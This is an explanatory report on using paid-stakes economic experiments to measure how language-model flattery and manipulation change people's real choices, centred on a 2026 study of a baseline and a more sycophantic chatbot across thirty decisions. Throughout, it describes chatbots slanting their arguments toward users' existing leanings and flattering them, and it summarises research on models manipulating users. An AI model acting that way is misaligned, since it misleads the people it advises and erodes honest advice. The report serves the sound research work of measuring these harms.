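# Paid-stakes experiments as a way to measure what AI does to people

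## What a paid-stakes experiment is and what it can say about AI

A paid-stakes experiment is a study in which participants' choices affect how much money they or other people receive. Economists, who usually call such experiments "incentivized", have run them for more than half a century to study how people trade, save, gamble and share. Since 2025, a few research groups have run versions in which the participant reads about a decision, talks it over with a language model, and then decides with money at stake.

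These groups want to know whether a model's flattery or manipulation changes what its users do, which is surprisingly hard to find out. Researchers could collect self-reports, which are people's own accounts of their feelings, beliefs or intentions, or ratings, which are the scores people give the model's answers. They could also run a benchmark, in which they score the model's replies to a fixed set of prompts without involving any users. With simulated users, a second language model plays the human side of the conversation. A paid choice records what a person does after the conversation, when the decision costs or earns them something.

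### Sycophancy and manipulation

The word "sycophant" combines the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and in Athens it came to mean someone who brought false accusations for personal gain (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, 2025). AI researchers use it for a model that adapts its output to please the user even when the result is wrong. According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a popular definition comes from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who describe sycophancy as a tendency to favor answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

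That definition works for factual questions, but it is not much help when someone is deciding how much of $3 to share with a stranger, because that question has no true answer. This report therefore uses a broader definition, in which sycophancy is an AI's tendency to support, agree with or flatter the user more than the merits justify. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) places the boundary where accommodating the user starts to make the model less honest about what is known, so on that view a model can be warm without being sycophantic.

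Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, avoided having to judge what the merits of a decision justify. They listed arguments on each side. For a dull counting job paid by the piece, the good hourly wage is a reason to do more and the boredom is a reason to do less. Then they checked whether their chatbot raised an argument more often with users who already leaned toward the side it supports. The argument is the same in both conversations, so a difference in how often it comes up must stem from the user. This difference doesn't prove sycophancy, since a person who leans toward more counting may really mind the boredom less, and an adviser should take that into account. Batzner and colleagues point out more generally that researchers have not clearly distinguished sycophancy from personalization.

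*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the fullest treatment of manipulation. It classes manipulation as one kind of persuasion, which covers any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is a special case of manipulation. Coercion, which closes off options by force, and nudging, which rearranges them, are separate categories.

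One adviser might recommend a savings fund because its fees are low, while another recommends the same fund by citing a midnight deadline that does not exist. The first is persuasion and the second is manipulation, but both clients may buy the fund, so the purchases alone can't distinguish the two cases. This is why Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm, which occurs whenever a model attempts manipulation, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off.

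The two traits also call for different experiments. A sycophantic model pushes people toward the choice they already favor, so the experimenter has to record each participant's initial leaning. A manipulative adviser usually steers people toward a particular choice regardless of their leaning, so the experimenter instead needs to know which choice that is.

### Three targets of measurement

Questions about a model's influence mix up what the model does, what people think of it, and what people then do. Akbulut and colleagues use "propensity" for how often a model uses manipulative cues and "efficacy" for how successfully it changes beliefs and behaviour. Developers would like to use propensity as a proxy for efficacy, because they can observe a model's behaviour before releasing it. In the DeepMind experiments, however, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much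 people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

Benchmarks measure the first target. *PARROT* (2025), which presents its own sycophancy benchmark, reports that another, ELEPHANT, put 10,404 queries to 11 models and found that they affirmed users far more than human advisers do. In such tests, no user makes a decision or reports how the reply came across. Batzner and colleagues identified five common ways of measuring sycophancy, including giving the model a fictional user's biography and asking it "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues suggest a more modest name, such as "agreeableness bias", for results obtained without human judges. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* provides a rating instrument for the second target, people's perception of sycophancy.

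Paid choices measure the third target. A well-designed study can cover all three, as Conlon and Schwardmann did by coding the transcripts, asking participants how useful and enjoyable each chat had been, and recording what they chose. Their results also differed across targets. The chatbot slanted its arguments toward the user, yet on average it drew people with opposite leanings closer together.

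### Why pay for choices

The reasoning behind the payments goes back to *Experimental economics* (1976) by Vernon Smith, who later shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics. To test a theory of markets, experimenters have to know what the goods are worth to the traders, and with real goods they can only guess. Smith's solution was to induce the value by using worthless tokens and promising to buy them back. If a participant can redeem a first token for $5 and a second for $3, the experimenter knows the participant should pay up to $5 for the first and up to $3 for the second. The method depends on that promise, because, as Smith wrote in 1980, participants with no right to claim the money need not have any more reason to buy a token than investors have to buy stock in a company whose earnings they have no claim on.

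Smith set out the conditions under which this works in *Microeconomic Systems as an Experimental Science* (1982), and Healy states them concisely in his lecture notes, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026). Participants must always want more of the reward. If an action *a* earns M(*a*) dollars, and a person's utility *u* rises with every extra dollar, then the action that maximizes *u*(M(*a*)) also maximizes M(*a*). The experimenter does not need to know anything else about *u*, at least when the payments are certain.

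The reward must also depend on the choice in a way that participants understand, which Smith calls saliency. A flat fee for turning up does not qualify, because it stays the same whatever the person does. Much research on people who decide with AI help does not meet this condition. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 such studies from the literature up to November 2023. Of the 88 that described their pay, 41 mentioned only a flat base payment. Language models that stand in for human participants cannot meet the condition at all. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) looked at twelve published experiments on models. Some included a payment scheme in the prompt and others did not, but the money was hypothetical in all of them.

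Third, the reward must outweigh anything else participants care about during the task, such as saving effort or avoiding boredom. Smith called this dominance. He also required privacy, meaning that participants see only their own payoffs, so that envy and the wish to come first don't affect the results.

Dominance and privacy suit a market experiment, where participants' own values would interfere with the results, but they fit badly when the researcher wants to study those values. If money outweighed every other motive, nobody would give any away, and an experiment on generosity would measure nothing. In *Experimental methods* (2026), a reassessment of the field's rules, Gneezy concludes that induced-value theory is of limited use for social and moral choices. Payment still serves a purpose in experiments on those choices, but a different one, which is to make looking kind cost the participant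 money. Ideally, the money would outweigh laziness and the wish to please the experimenter without affecting kindness, but no payment scheme can guarantee this.

A chatbot that flatters someone by praising their generous impulse may make the impulse more pleasant to express, but it may not make them give more money. Researchers will find these effects hard to tell apart if the choice is only imagined, because it has no consequences for anyone.

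### The standard tasks

In the dictator game, one participant receives a sum of money and decides how much to pass to an anonymous person, who has no say. Conlon and Schwardmann used a $3 version in which the amount sent doubles but has a 10% chance of getting lost, so sending $1 gives the receiver $1.80 on average. The game measures how a person trades their own money against a stranger's, so there is no correct amount to send.

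A lottery choice measures attitudes to risk. Participants in the same study named the smallest guaranteed sum they would take instead of a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $3 and otherwise nothing. The ticket is worth $1.50 on average, so someone who would settle for $1.20 would give up 30 cents to avoid the risk.

Whether that person has a reason to answer honestly, rather than hold out for $2, depends on the payment rule. A rule is incentive-compatible if participants do best by choosing or answering according to their true preferences or beliefs. One standard rule for the lottery question draws a price at random after the answer. If the price is at least the sum the participant named, the participant sells the ticket at that price, and otherwise keeps it. Participants do at least as well by naming their true minimum as by giving any other answer, whatever price is drawn. For example,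 a participant whose true minimum is $1.20 but who claims $2 will keep the ticket when the draw is $1.60, missing a sale they wanted. If they claim 80 cents instead, they will have to sell when the draw is $1, which is less than their minimum.

In belief questions, participants earn money for accurate estimates. After the dictator game, participants in the same study guessed what share of the others had sent more than $1.50, and a guess within five percentage points of the truth could earn a 25-cent bonus.

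Participants often make many decisions in one session, and the last tool is to pay them for only one, drawn at random. Charness, Gneezy and Halladay (2016), in *Experimental methods: Pay one or pay all*, explain that this keeps one decision from affecting another. If every decision were paid, a person who had done well early on might take bigger risks later because they felt richer, or might use one decision to insure against a bad result in another.

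### What a small chance of payment is worth

The random draw lowers the expected stakes of each choice. A choice worth $1 with a 1% chance of taking effect has an expected value of one cent. To bring that back to $1, the experimenter would have to raise the prize to $100.

In theory, participants should choose honestly even if their choice has only a small chance of counting. Let *p* be that chance. The participant's expected utility is *p* times the utility of the chosen option, plus (1 − *p*) times something the choice cannot affect. Whatever option is best at *p* = 1 is therefore also best at *p* = 0.01, so the rule remains incentive-compatible. But dominance weakens as *p* falls, because the expected gain from choosing well shrinks. If a minute's thought would improve the outcome by 20 cents, at *p* = 0.01 it adds only a fifth of a cent to the expected payoff, which can easily be too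 little to outweigh boredom.

Conlon and Schwardmann used chances of this size to measure demand for AI advice. For nine of the ten tasks in a session, they asked whether the participant would rather discuss that task or a later one with a chatbot. They then carried out one of the nine answers for a randomly selected 1% of participants, so each answer had about a one-in-900 chance of being carried out. For a participant to whom the preferred chat was worth $1, the expected value of choosing it was about a tenth of a cent. Stakes this small make the choice closer to a survey question than the word "incentivized" suggests, though people may take a small chance of a real consequence more seriously than its expected value warrants. *Shall we pay all?* reports a dictator-game experiment in which giving looked similar whether everyone or only a random subset was paid.

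### What an accuracy bonus rewards

The belief question has a different problem. A participant who wants the bonus will report the range they think most likely rather than their average belief. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that about 20% of the others were generous and a 40% chance that about 70% were. Their average belief is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 40%. If they report 40, they will almost certainly miss the bonus, because neither possibility is within five points of it. If they report 20, they will win it six times in ten.

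Canen and Chakraborty (2022), in *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, prove the general result that, under fairly mild conditions, a bonus for landing within a band rewards reporting the mode (the most likely value) or something close to it. A payment that falls with the square of the error rewards reporting the mean, because the expected squared error equals the variance of the belief, which the report cannot change, plus the squared distance between the report and the mean. A payment that falls with the absolute error rewards reporting the median. With no payment, even a perfectly rational person has no particular reason to report one of these over another.

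This can distort measurements of AI's influence. Suppose a chatbot persuades the participant above that the generous possibility has a 55% chance, up from 40%. Their average belief rises from 40 to 47.5, but their best report rises from 20 to 70. Suppose instead that the chatbot lowers the chance to 10%. Their average belief falls to 25, but their best report stays at 20. An experiment using this bonus would show a large effect from the first conversation and none from the second, although the second moved the average belief twice as far.

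The measured effect can even have the wrong sign. In an example from Canen and Chakraborty, a person's belief has a mode of 0.142 and a mean of 0.273. An experimenter then reveals that the true value is 0.17. As the belief moves toward 0.17, the mode rises and the mean falls, so a researcher who mistakes reported modes for means would conclude that the mean rose.

A payment rule that is sound in theory can also fail with real people. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied the binarized scoring rule, a leading method that rewards accurate probability estimates with a better chance of winning a prize. In theory nobody gains by misreporting, but in their experiments, giving participants information about the incentives made them misreport more often. They argue that a payment rule should be shown to work in practice as well as in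 theory.

### Control groups and the size of an effect

Payment makes a choice worth recording, but it does not show what caused the choice. People who consult a chatbot about an investment may differ from people who do not, perhaps because they are less sure of themselves, and a researcher who simply compared the two groups would wrongly attribute the effect of that difference to the chatbot. Random assignment addresses this problem by letting chance decide who talks to the AI. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance, and they average out with enough participants.

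The comparison group, or control group, determines which effect an experiment measures. Conlon and Schwardmann had participants make some decisions with no chat, some after an ordinary chat, and some after a chat with the model under standing instructions that made it more sycophantic. Comparing chat with no chat measures the effect of consulting this AI, including both its flattery and its useful information, while comparing the two kinds of chat measures the effect of extra flattery. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, the control group turned over information cards that favoured one side, much as the model did in conversation. The difference between those groups therefore shows what a slanted conversation adds to slanted reading, not the whole effect of slanted advice.

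Comparing effects across tasks also requires a common unit, because some tasks measure choices in dollars and others in the number of counting exercises. Researchers divide each effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much choices vary between people. In a hypothetical dictator game where gifts have an SD of $1, advice that raises the average gift by 20 cents has an effect of 0.2 SD. If the number of counting exercises has an SD of ten, advice that adds two exercises on average also has an effect of 0.2 SD.

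The same unit can measure sycophancy, as a change in the gap between people who lean toward generosity and people who lean against it. Suppose that without AI the first group sends $2.00 on average and the second sends 60 cents, and that after a chat they send $1.90 and 75 cents. The gap has narrowed from $1.40 to $1.15, a convergence of 0.25 SD. A wider gap would be divergence, which we would expect if flattery pushed people further in the direction they already leaned. The average gift across both groups could stay the same in either case, so an experimenter who didn't ask about first leanings would miss the effect.

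## What changes when the money goes from nothing to small to large

Researchers who pay for choices assume that people would choose differently without the pay. Payment may lead people to think harder, which should make their answers more accurate. It may also discourage careless answers and answers meant to impress the researcher. And it puts a price on generosity and on any other principle that people can act on only by giving up money. These effects need not occur together, so a payment that changes how much people give might not improve their reasoning.

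### From nothing to a little

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 studies that varied how much participants could earn through their performance, often with zero as the lowest amount. They included studies they happened to know and every such article in four leading economics journals from 1990 to 1998. Because this sampling was opportunistic, they suggest reading the review as an informed essay.

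Payment usually left average performance unchanged. When performance did improve, the gain usually came from moving from no pay to low pay, and multiplying a modest payment by 2, 4 or 20 brought no similar improvement. The effect also depended on the task. In a study by Libby and Lipe, participants tried to remember 28 checks that accountants use when auditing a firm. Those who earned 10 cents per item, with a $5 bonus for the top five people, recalled 12.0 items on average, compared with 9.8 for those on a flat fee. When participants only had to recognize the items on a list, the scores were 16.3 and 15.8. Searching memory for longer helps people recall more items, but it helps less with recognizing items already on the page.

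Camerer and Hogarth explain such differences by comparing thinking to production. Effort is the labor, and a person's skills and rules of thumb are the capital. Extra effort achieves little if the person lacks the right skills or rules of thumb, or if the task is so easy that everyone already does it well.

Extra effort can even do harm. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict from students' grades which students had won honors. They gave participants a simple formula and told them that it was right 70% of the time and hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly followed it and got 66% right. Participants who earned 10 cents per correct prediction tended to use their own judgment instead, and got 63% right. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth say that many of the findings of harm need replication. But the formula was in effect accurate advice, so paying for correct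 answers in an AI experiment may change how much participants rely on the AI, as well as how carefully they think about its answers.

Payment affected the spread of answers more consistently, often reducing it, probably because fewer people answered thoughtlessly. In one study of how much people would pay for something, higher stakes left the average the same but halved the standard deviation (SD). This matters when comparing effects in SD units. If a chatbot raises the average bid by 20 cents, the effect is 0.2 SD when bids have an SD of $1, but the same 20 cents is 0.4 SD when payment has reduced the SD to 50 cents.

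### From a little to a month's income

Few researchers can afford to test whether very large sums would make people reason better. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases* (2023), tested this by running their experiment in Nairobi, with 1,236 university students whose median income was about $120 a month. Some students could earn $1.30 for a correct answer, a typical laboratory bonus, and others could earn $130.

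The tasks were classic demonstrations of errors in reasoning. In one, participants estimate how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram, if 1% of women her age have the disease, the test detects 80% of cases, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it test positive. The answer is therefore 80 divided by 1,030, or just under 8%, but most people guess far higher because they neglect how rare the disease is. In another task, participants see four cards and choose which ones they must turn over to find out whether a rule is false. The other two tasks in the table below are trick questions. In one of them, a bat and a ball together cost 110 shillings, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, although 10 is the answer that comes to mind first.

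| Share of correct answers | No bonus | $1.30 | $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, given as probabilities | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, given as numbers of people | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Card task, abstract version | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Card task, set in a bar with a drinking age | 53% | 59% | 62% |

Only the last two columns compare randomly assigned groups. Every student did an unpaid task first and a paid one afterwards, so practice or fatigue could explain part of the difference between no bonus and $1.30.

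Students offered the large bonus took it seriously, spending 39% more time on each question than those who could earn $1.30. Yet the ten-point gain on the trick questions was the only improvement Enke and colleagues could distinguish from chance. For the two abstract tasks, their data rule out gains of more than three or four points. The evidence is weaker for the tasks set in a familiar situation or stated in numbers of people, where gains as large as 14 to 18 points remain possible.

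Within each group, too, an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of solving it. Enke and colleagues conclude that people need the right way of looking at these problems and don't find it just by trying harder. The trick questions are different because anyone who doubts their first answer can check it with simple addition.

Economists overestimated how much bonuses would improve performance. Enke and colleagues showed 68 researchers, 23 of them Harvard students, how participants had performed without a bonus and asked them to predict performance with a small and a large bonus. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the large one to improve it by another 25%.

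### Gifts, offers and purchases

Payment can change people's choices about giving or buying, even though it can't make those choices more accurate. In the studies that Camerer and Hogarth reviewed, when the money was real rather than imagined, people in dictator games usually kept substantially more, and people choosing among gambles tended to take fewer risks. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that participants like to appear generous and daring, but act that way less when it can cost them money.

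Once the money is real, adding more of it has a much smaller effect. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined experiments with 3,233 participants and excluded hypothetical choices. Across 18 comparisons in dictator games, people offered a smaller share when the stakes were higher, but only by about 0.14 standard deviations. They might still give more dollars, since a fifth of $100 is more than a third of $10.

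Most of those comparisons involved modest sums, with a median of $20 in the high-stakes condition. Larney and colleagues found signs that the effect grows with the ratio between the stakes, and their fitted line predicts a drop of about 0.44 SD when the stakes rise a hundredfold. Raising the stakes that much would turn the $3 game in Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot study into a $300 game. The prediction is shaky because only one of the dictator-game studies raised the stakes that far, with 45 people in each of two versions. The effect was 1.10 SD when participants decided how much to give, and slightly below zero when they decided how much to take.

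In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Higher stakes hardly changed what people offered (0.02 SD), perhaps because a low offer becomes riskier as the sum grows. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen et al., 2011) reports that rejections of low offers, however, approached zero as the stakes rose. The experiment took place in northeast India, where a day's work paid around $2, and used sums from 20 rupees to 20,000 (about $410). Rejecting an offer of a fifth of the sum cost 8 cents at the lowest stakes and $82 at the highest. An experiment with small stakes may therefore measure offers accurately but exaggerate how often people reject unfair ones.

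When no money is at stake, people can greatly overstate their willingness to buy. In one study that Camerer and Hogarth describe, researchers asked people whether they would buy a juicer, a calculator or some chocolate. About 31% said yes when the question was hypothetical and 9% bought when it was real, an unusually wide gap. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (2020) and found that people overstate what they would pay by about 21% on average.

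### Payment rules that backfire

Payment can also make answers worse, particularly when researchers pay people to state their beliefs. One example is the binarized scoring rule, which rewards accurate estimates with a better chance of winning a prize. When Danz and colleagues tested it, a computer chose a red or a blue urn, and participants then reported the probability *q* that it was red. They won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the urn was red, and 1 − *q*² if it was blue.

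Suppose the true probability of red is 80%. Someone who honestly reports 80% wins the $8 prize 96% of the time if the urn is red and 36% of the time if it is blue, so the overall chance of winning is 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%. Any other report lowers that chance, but reporting 70% lowers it only to 83%. That one-point difference is worth 8 cents, and each report had only a one-in-15 chance of counting, so the expected loss was about half a cent.

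Danz and colleagues told participants the true probability and asked them to report it back. Everyone heard that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw how each possible report would change their chances, depending on which urn the computer had chosen. That group gave false reports 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% in a group without these details. Many false reports were too close to 50%. Some participants explained that they reported near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer had chosen. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, which reanalyzed the original data, confirms that false reports tended toward 50%.

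A bias of this kind can hide a real difference. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study in which men were more overconfident than women, which helped to explain why more men chose to compete in a tournament. They found the same gap in confidence when they withheld the details of the payment rule, but it disappeared when they supplied them. The same bias could shrink the measured effect in a study of persuasion. If a chatbot moves someone's belief from 50% to 80%, but the person reports 70% to be safe, the researcher will record an effect of 20 points instead of 30.

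The obvious remedy is to pay for accuracy but show participants the full payment formula only if they ask. Danz and colleagues did this with the second group, and only one of its 60 members asked. This does not fit well with Smith's condition that participants understand how their choices affect their reward.

Another option is to pay a flat fee and ask people what they believe. Burdea and Woon, in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, found no difference in average accuracy between a flat fee and two sophisticated payment rules. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, later compared the same two rules with unpaid answers. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of that study, the binarized rule led to larger errors than no payment, even among people who were good with numbers. Danz and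 colleagues cite earlier experiments in which paid answers were better than unpaid ones, so the question is open. In an online study of AI advice, though, a complicated rule may confuse participants more than it encourages honesty.

### How studies of AI advice pay people

Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions and found little agreement on how to pay participants. Fifty-two offered a bonus, most often for accuracy, and the researchers running them rarely explained how they chose the amount. One study added 5 cents for a correct final prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. Another told participants that at least the top half would earn a $2 bonus, then paid it to everyone.

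The reporting is also patchy. Only 12 of the 97 papers considered how the pay might have affected their results, and only five discussed how the pay was explained to participants. The review's figure of 41 studies with only a flat base payment should apparently be 36, since it counts 83 that mention base pay and 47 of those add a bonus.

A few of the studies varied the bonus, with mixed results. In one, the size of the reward affected how much people over-relied on the AI. In another, the amount at stake did not affect how much laypeople trusted a model, but the researchers tested only a narrow range of amounts. Neither study was about flattery or manipulation, and the review covers nothing published after November 2023. The argument for paying people in chatbot experiments is therefore based largely on research that did not involve chatbots.

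That research mostly shows how payment changes what people do, whereas a chatbot experiment has to measure how much the chatbot changes what they do. Suppose 31% of people say they would buy a juicer, but only 9% really buy one, and a flattering sales chatbot raises the first figure to 41%. If real purchases also rose by ten points, to 19%, the unpaid study would have measured the chatbot's effect correctly, even though it greatly overestimated how many people buy juicers. But real purchases might rise only to 10%, or not at all. To find out, a researcher would need four groups, one for each combination of chatbot or no chatbot and real or hypothetical money.

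The Nairobi experiment included a similar test, but with a random number instead of a chatbot, and a small and a large bonus instead of no money and real money. Students produced a number near 20 or near 80, depending on the last digit of their phone number. They then said whether, for example, light takes more or fewer minutes than that to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave their own estimate. With the small bonus, each additional point in the random number raised the estimate by 0.49 points, so students with the high number guessed about 30 minutes more. With the large bonus, which was a hundred times the small one, each point raised the estimate by 0.51, so the extra money did not reduce the influence of an irrelevant number. Higher stakes might make more of a difference with a chatbot, because its arguments are usually more relevant than a phone number and people can examine them.

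### Which outcomes need real money

Payment should matter most when the choice involves a sacrifice or a temptation. In a hypothetical experiment, a user can enjoy a chatbot's praise and offer it an imagined gift, or agree with its sales pitch and make an imagined purchase, without spending any money. Cheating is the extreme case. A person who only imagines misreporting a die roll for an extra dollar gains nothing and may look dishonest, so the temptation the researcher wants to study is missing. A small payment is enough to create it, but may not show what people would do for a large one.

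Payment should matter least for mistakes that people can't correct by trying harder. If an AI adviser presents a medical risk without mentioning how rare the disease is, a user who doesn't know that rarity matters will probably be misled whether the right answer is worth nothing, $1.30 or $130. But Camerer and Hogarth point out that a short experiment gives people no time to learn new skills. Outside the laboratory, someone with a lot to lose can take a class, practice, or get a second opinion before deciding.

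## Flattering advice tested on thirty decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann measured directly how much a chatbot changes what people choose. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 US adults online and gave each ten decisions drawn at random from a set of thirty. The set ranges from estimating a tax bill to sharing money with a stranger, and they took it almost whole from an earlier study of economic decisions. That kept them from picking decisions where flattery works especially well or especially badly.

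### From first leaning to final choice

Participants read about a decision, answered two questions to check their understanding, and clicked a button to say which way they leaned. In the dictator game, the buttons read "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". Participants were then randomly assigned to go straight to their final choice (the control condition) or to talk first to either a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Everyone made at least three decisions in each condition, in random order.

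Both chatbots had instructions to be friendly and to reply in about two sentences. The more sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning" and in their reasons. Each chat opened with a prewritten message that described the decision and the participant's leaning. Participants could edit the message but did so only 14% of the time, so the leaning was usually described in the researchers' words. Chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes. On average, participants wrote about 80 words and the chatbot about 160.

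Two of the published conversations, both about a public goods game, illustrate the difference. In the game, three people each receive $3 and secretly decide how much to put into a shared fund. The researchers multiply the fund by 1.2 and divide it equally, so each dollar put in returns 40 cents to every member, including the person who gave it. Both participants leaned toward contributing little. The baseline chatbot explained the 40-cent return but also suggested a moderate contribution, and the participant put in $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot encouraged the other participant to trust their instincts and past experience, and that participant put in nothing.

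### Which answers earned money

Twenty-four of the thirty tasks involved real payments. The other six asked for hypothetical choices or forecasts:

- the extra monthly cost they would accept for a hybrid car
- the price they would pay for two bags of coffee
- the amount the government should spend to cure a disease
- their support for a policy that raises both incomes and prices
- the value of a stock investment after three years
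- the payment today that would be worth as much to them as $100 in six months

At the end of the session, the researchers drew one of each participant's tasks at random and carried out that decision, so each choice had roughly a one-in-ten chance of counting. Many tasks had a top prize of $3, or about 30 cents in expected value, but choosing well often made a much smaller difference. In the investment task, participants split an imaginary $1,000 between a savings account paying 2% and a stock fund that had historically returned about 5% a year. If this task was drawn, they would receive the value of their portfolio a year later, divided by 350. Moving the whole sum from savings to stocks would raise its expected value by $30, which comes to about 9 cents after the division and less than a cent after allowing for the draw. The counting task had more serious consequences, because participants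 had to do all the jobs they had signed up for, at 25 cents each, if it was drawn.

Participants could earn another 25 cents if a language model rated their conversations as more engaged and on-topic than those of half the others. The bonus discouraged people from staying silent during the chat, but it also gave them a financial reason to focus on the chatbot. Ordinary users get no such payment, but they have usually chosen to ask for advice, so they could be more or less attentive than the participants.

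Participants earned nothing for stating a leaning, rating a chat as useful or enjoyable, or saying how certain they felt about a choice. The unpaid leanings still predicted behavior well. Without a chat, people who leaned toward the higher number chose higher numbers on average in all thirty tasks. Participants were randomly assigned to conditions after stating their leaning, so careless clicking should have been equally common in every condition.

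Conlon and Schwardmann compare the chatbot's effect across several types of task, such as moral and non-moral ones, but they do not compare paid tasks with hypothetical ones. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the payments made a difference.

### How far the chatbots took the user's side

To check whether the chatbots were sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read every transcript and mark which arguments came up, from a list of 201 across the thirty tasks. They report that the baseline chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning than if it opposed it, and that the gap was 59 points for the more sycophantic chatbot.

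Their regression table implies differences about half that large. The baseline chatbot raised a typical argument for the "up" choice with 41% of users who leaned up and 27% of users who leaned down, a difference of 14 points. For a typical argument on the other side, the difference was about 15 points, and the figure of 29 is the sum of the two. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the differences were 32 and 26 points, so the extra line in its instructions still doubled the slant. Overall, 62% of the baseline chatbot's arguments and 77% of the more sycophantic chatbot's favored the user's side.

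The research setting did not cause the slant. When Conlon and Schwardmann removed the sentence telling the baseline chatbot that it was part of a study, or the instruction to be brief, the share of supporting arguments in its opening replies hardly changed. The chatbot was also about as sycophantic as the average of the other models they tested.

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers have used "sycophancy" for behaviors as different as agreeing with a false claim, praising the user too much and withholding criticism. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore also measured agreement and flattery, each on a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 is neutral. Claude rated the baseline chatbot above 5 on both scales in every task.

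Four research assistants read a sample of 160 conversations and rated the baseline chatbot as less sycophantic than Claude did, giving it an average of 5.4 for flattery and 5.8 for agreement, compared with Claude's 6.3 and 7.5. They scored the more sycophantic chatbot clearly higher than the baseline, by 0.7 points for flattery and 1.2 for agreement. The baseline results therefore describe an adviser that favored the user's side but, to human readers, hardly flattered at all.

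### The gap between opposite leanings

Conlon and Schwardmann measure convergence by the gap between people who leaned up and people who leaned down, in SDs of the control group's choices in each task. They estimate this equation:

choice = α + β₀ × Up + β₁ × Chat × Up + β₂ × Chat × Down + error

"Up" equals 1 for a participant who leaned up and 0 otherwise, "Down" is the reverse, and "Chat" equals 1 after a conversation. In the control group, which had no chat, people who leaned down choose α on average and people who leaned up choose α + β₀, so the gap is β₀. A chat changes the average choice by β₁ for people who leaned up and by β₂ for people who leaned down, so it changes the gap by β₁ − β₂. This difference is negative if the choices converge and positive if they diverge.

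The estimate of β₀ is 1.028. For the baseline chatbot, β₁ is −0.113 and β₂ is 0.103, so the gap changes by −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216. The table sets α to zero, so every figure is measured relative to the average choice of people who leaned down and had no chat.

| Average choice, in SD | Leaned down | Leaned up | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | 0 | 1.028 | 1.028 |
| Baseline chatbot | 0.103 | 0.915 | 0.812 |
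| More sycophantic chatbot | 0.021 | 1.016 | 0.995 |

The baseline chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic chatbot closed it by only 0.033 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate runs from 0.10 SD of convergence to 0.04 SD of divergence, so even this chatbot probably did not push people far apart. But the 0.18 SD difference between the two chatbots is much too large to be chance. In this experiment, the extra sycophancy pushed choices apart enough to roughly cancel the convergence that the baseline chatbot produced.

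Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a balanced chatbot, so the effect of ordinary sycophancy is unknown, but their data allow a rough guess. Across tasks and chatbots, convergence was about 0.011 SD lower for each additional percentage point of arguments that supported the user. If that relationship held over a wider range, a chatbot that divided its arguments evenly would have closed the gap by about 0.35 SD, and one that gave about 80% supporting arguments would have left it unchanged.

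The estimate of 0.216 SD is probably too high, because three of the tasks offered only two options. Suppose 95% of the people who lean toward cooperating with a partner go on to cooperate. If a chat makes some people switch, for whatever reason, nearly all the switches in this group will be away from cooperating, and the gap between the two sides shrinks. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge this problem. When they replaced the choices in these three tasks with participants' certainty that the "up" option was right, the convergence fell to 0.141 SD, still clearly different from zero. A labeling mistake in another task, about carbon offsets, matters less, since leaving that task out raises the main estimate only slightly, to 0.237 SD.

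The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and ten of these reductions were significant at the 10% level. The gap widened significantly only in the hypothetical coffee purchase. Thirty tests would produce about three significant results by chance, so the coffee task is weak evidence that chatbots widen the gap between shoppers.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found no significant differences between types of task, but these comparisons are imprecise. In moral tasks, which involve generosity and fairness, the estimated convergence was 0.07 SD, about half the average. The 95% interval ran from a convergence of 0.21 SD to a divergence of 0.07 SD, so the data are compatible with no convergence in these tasks.

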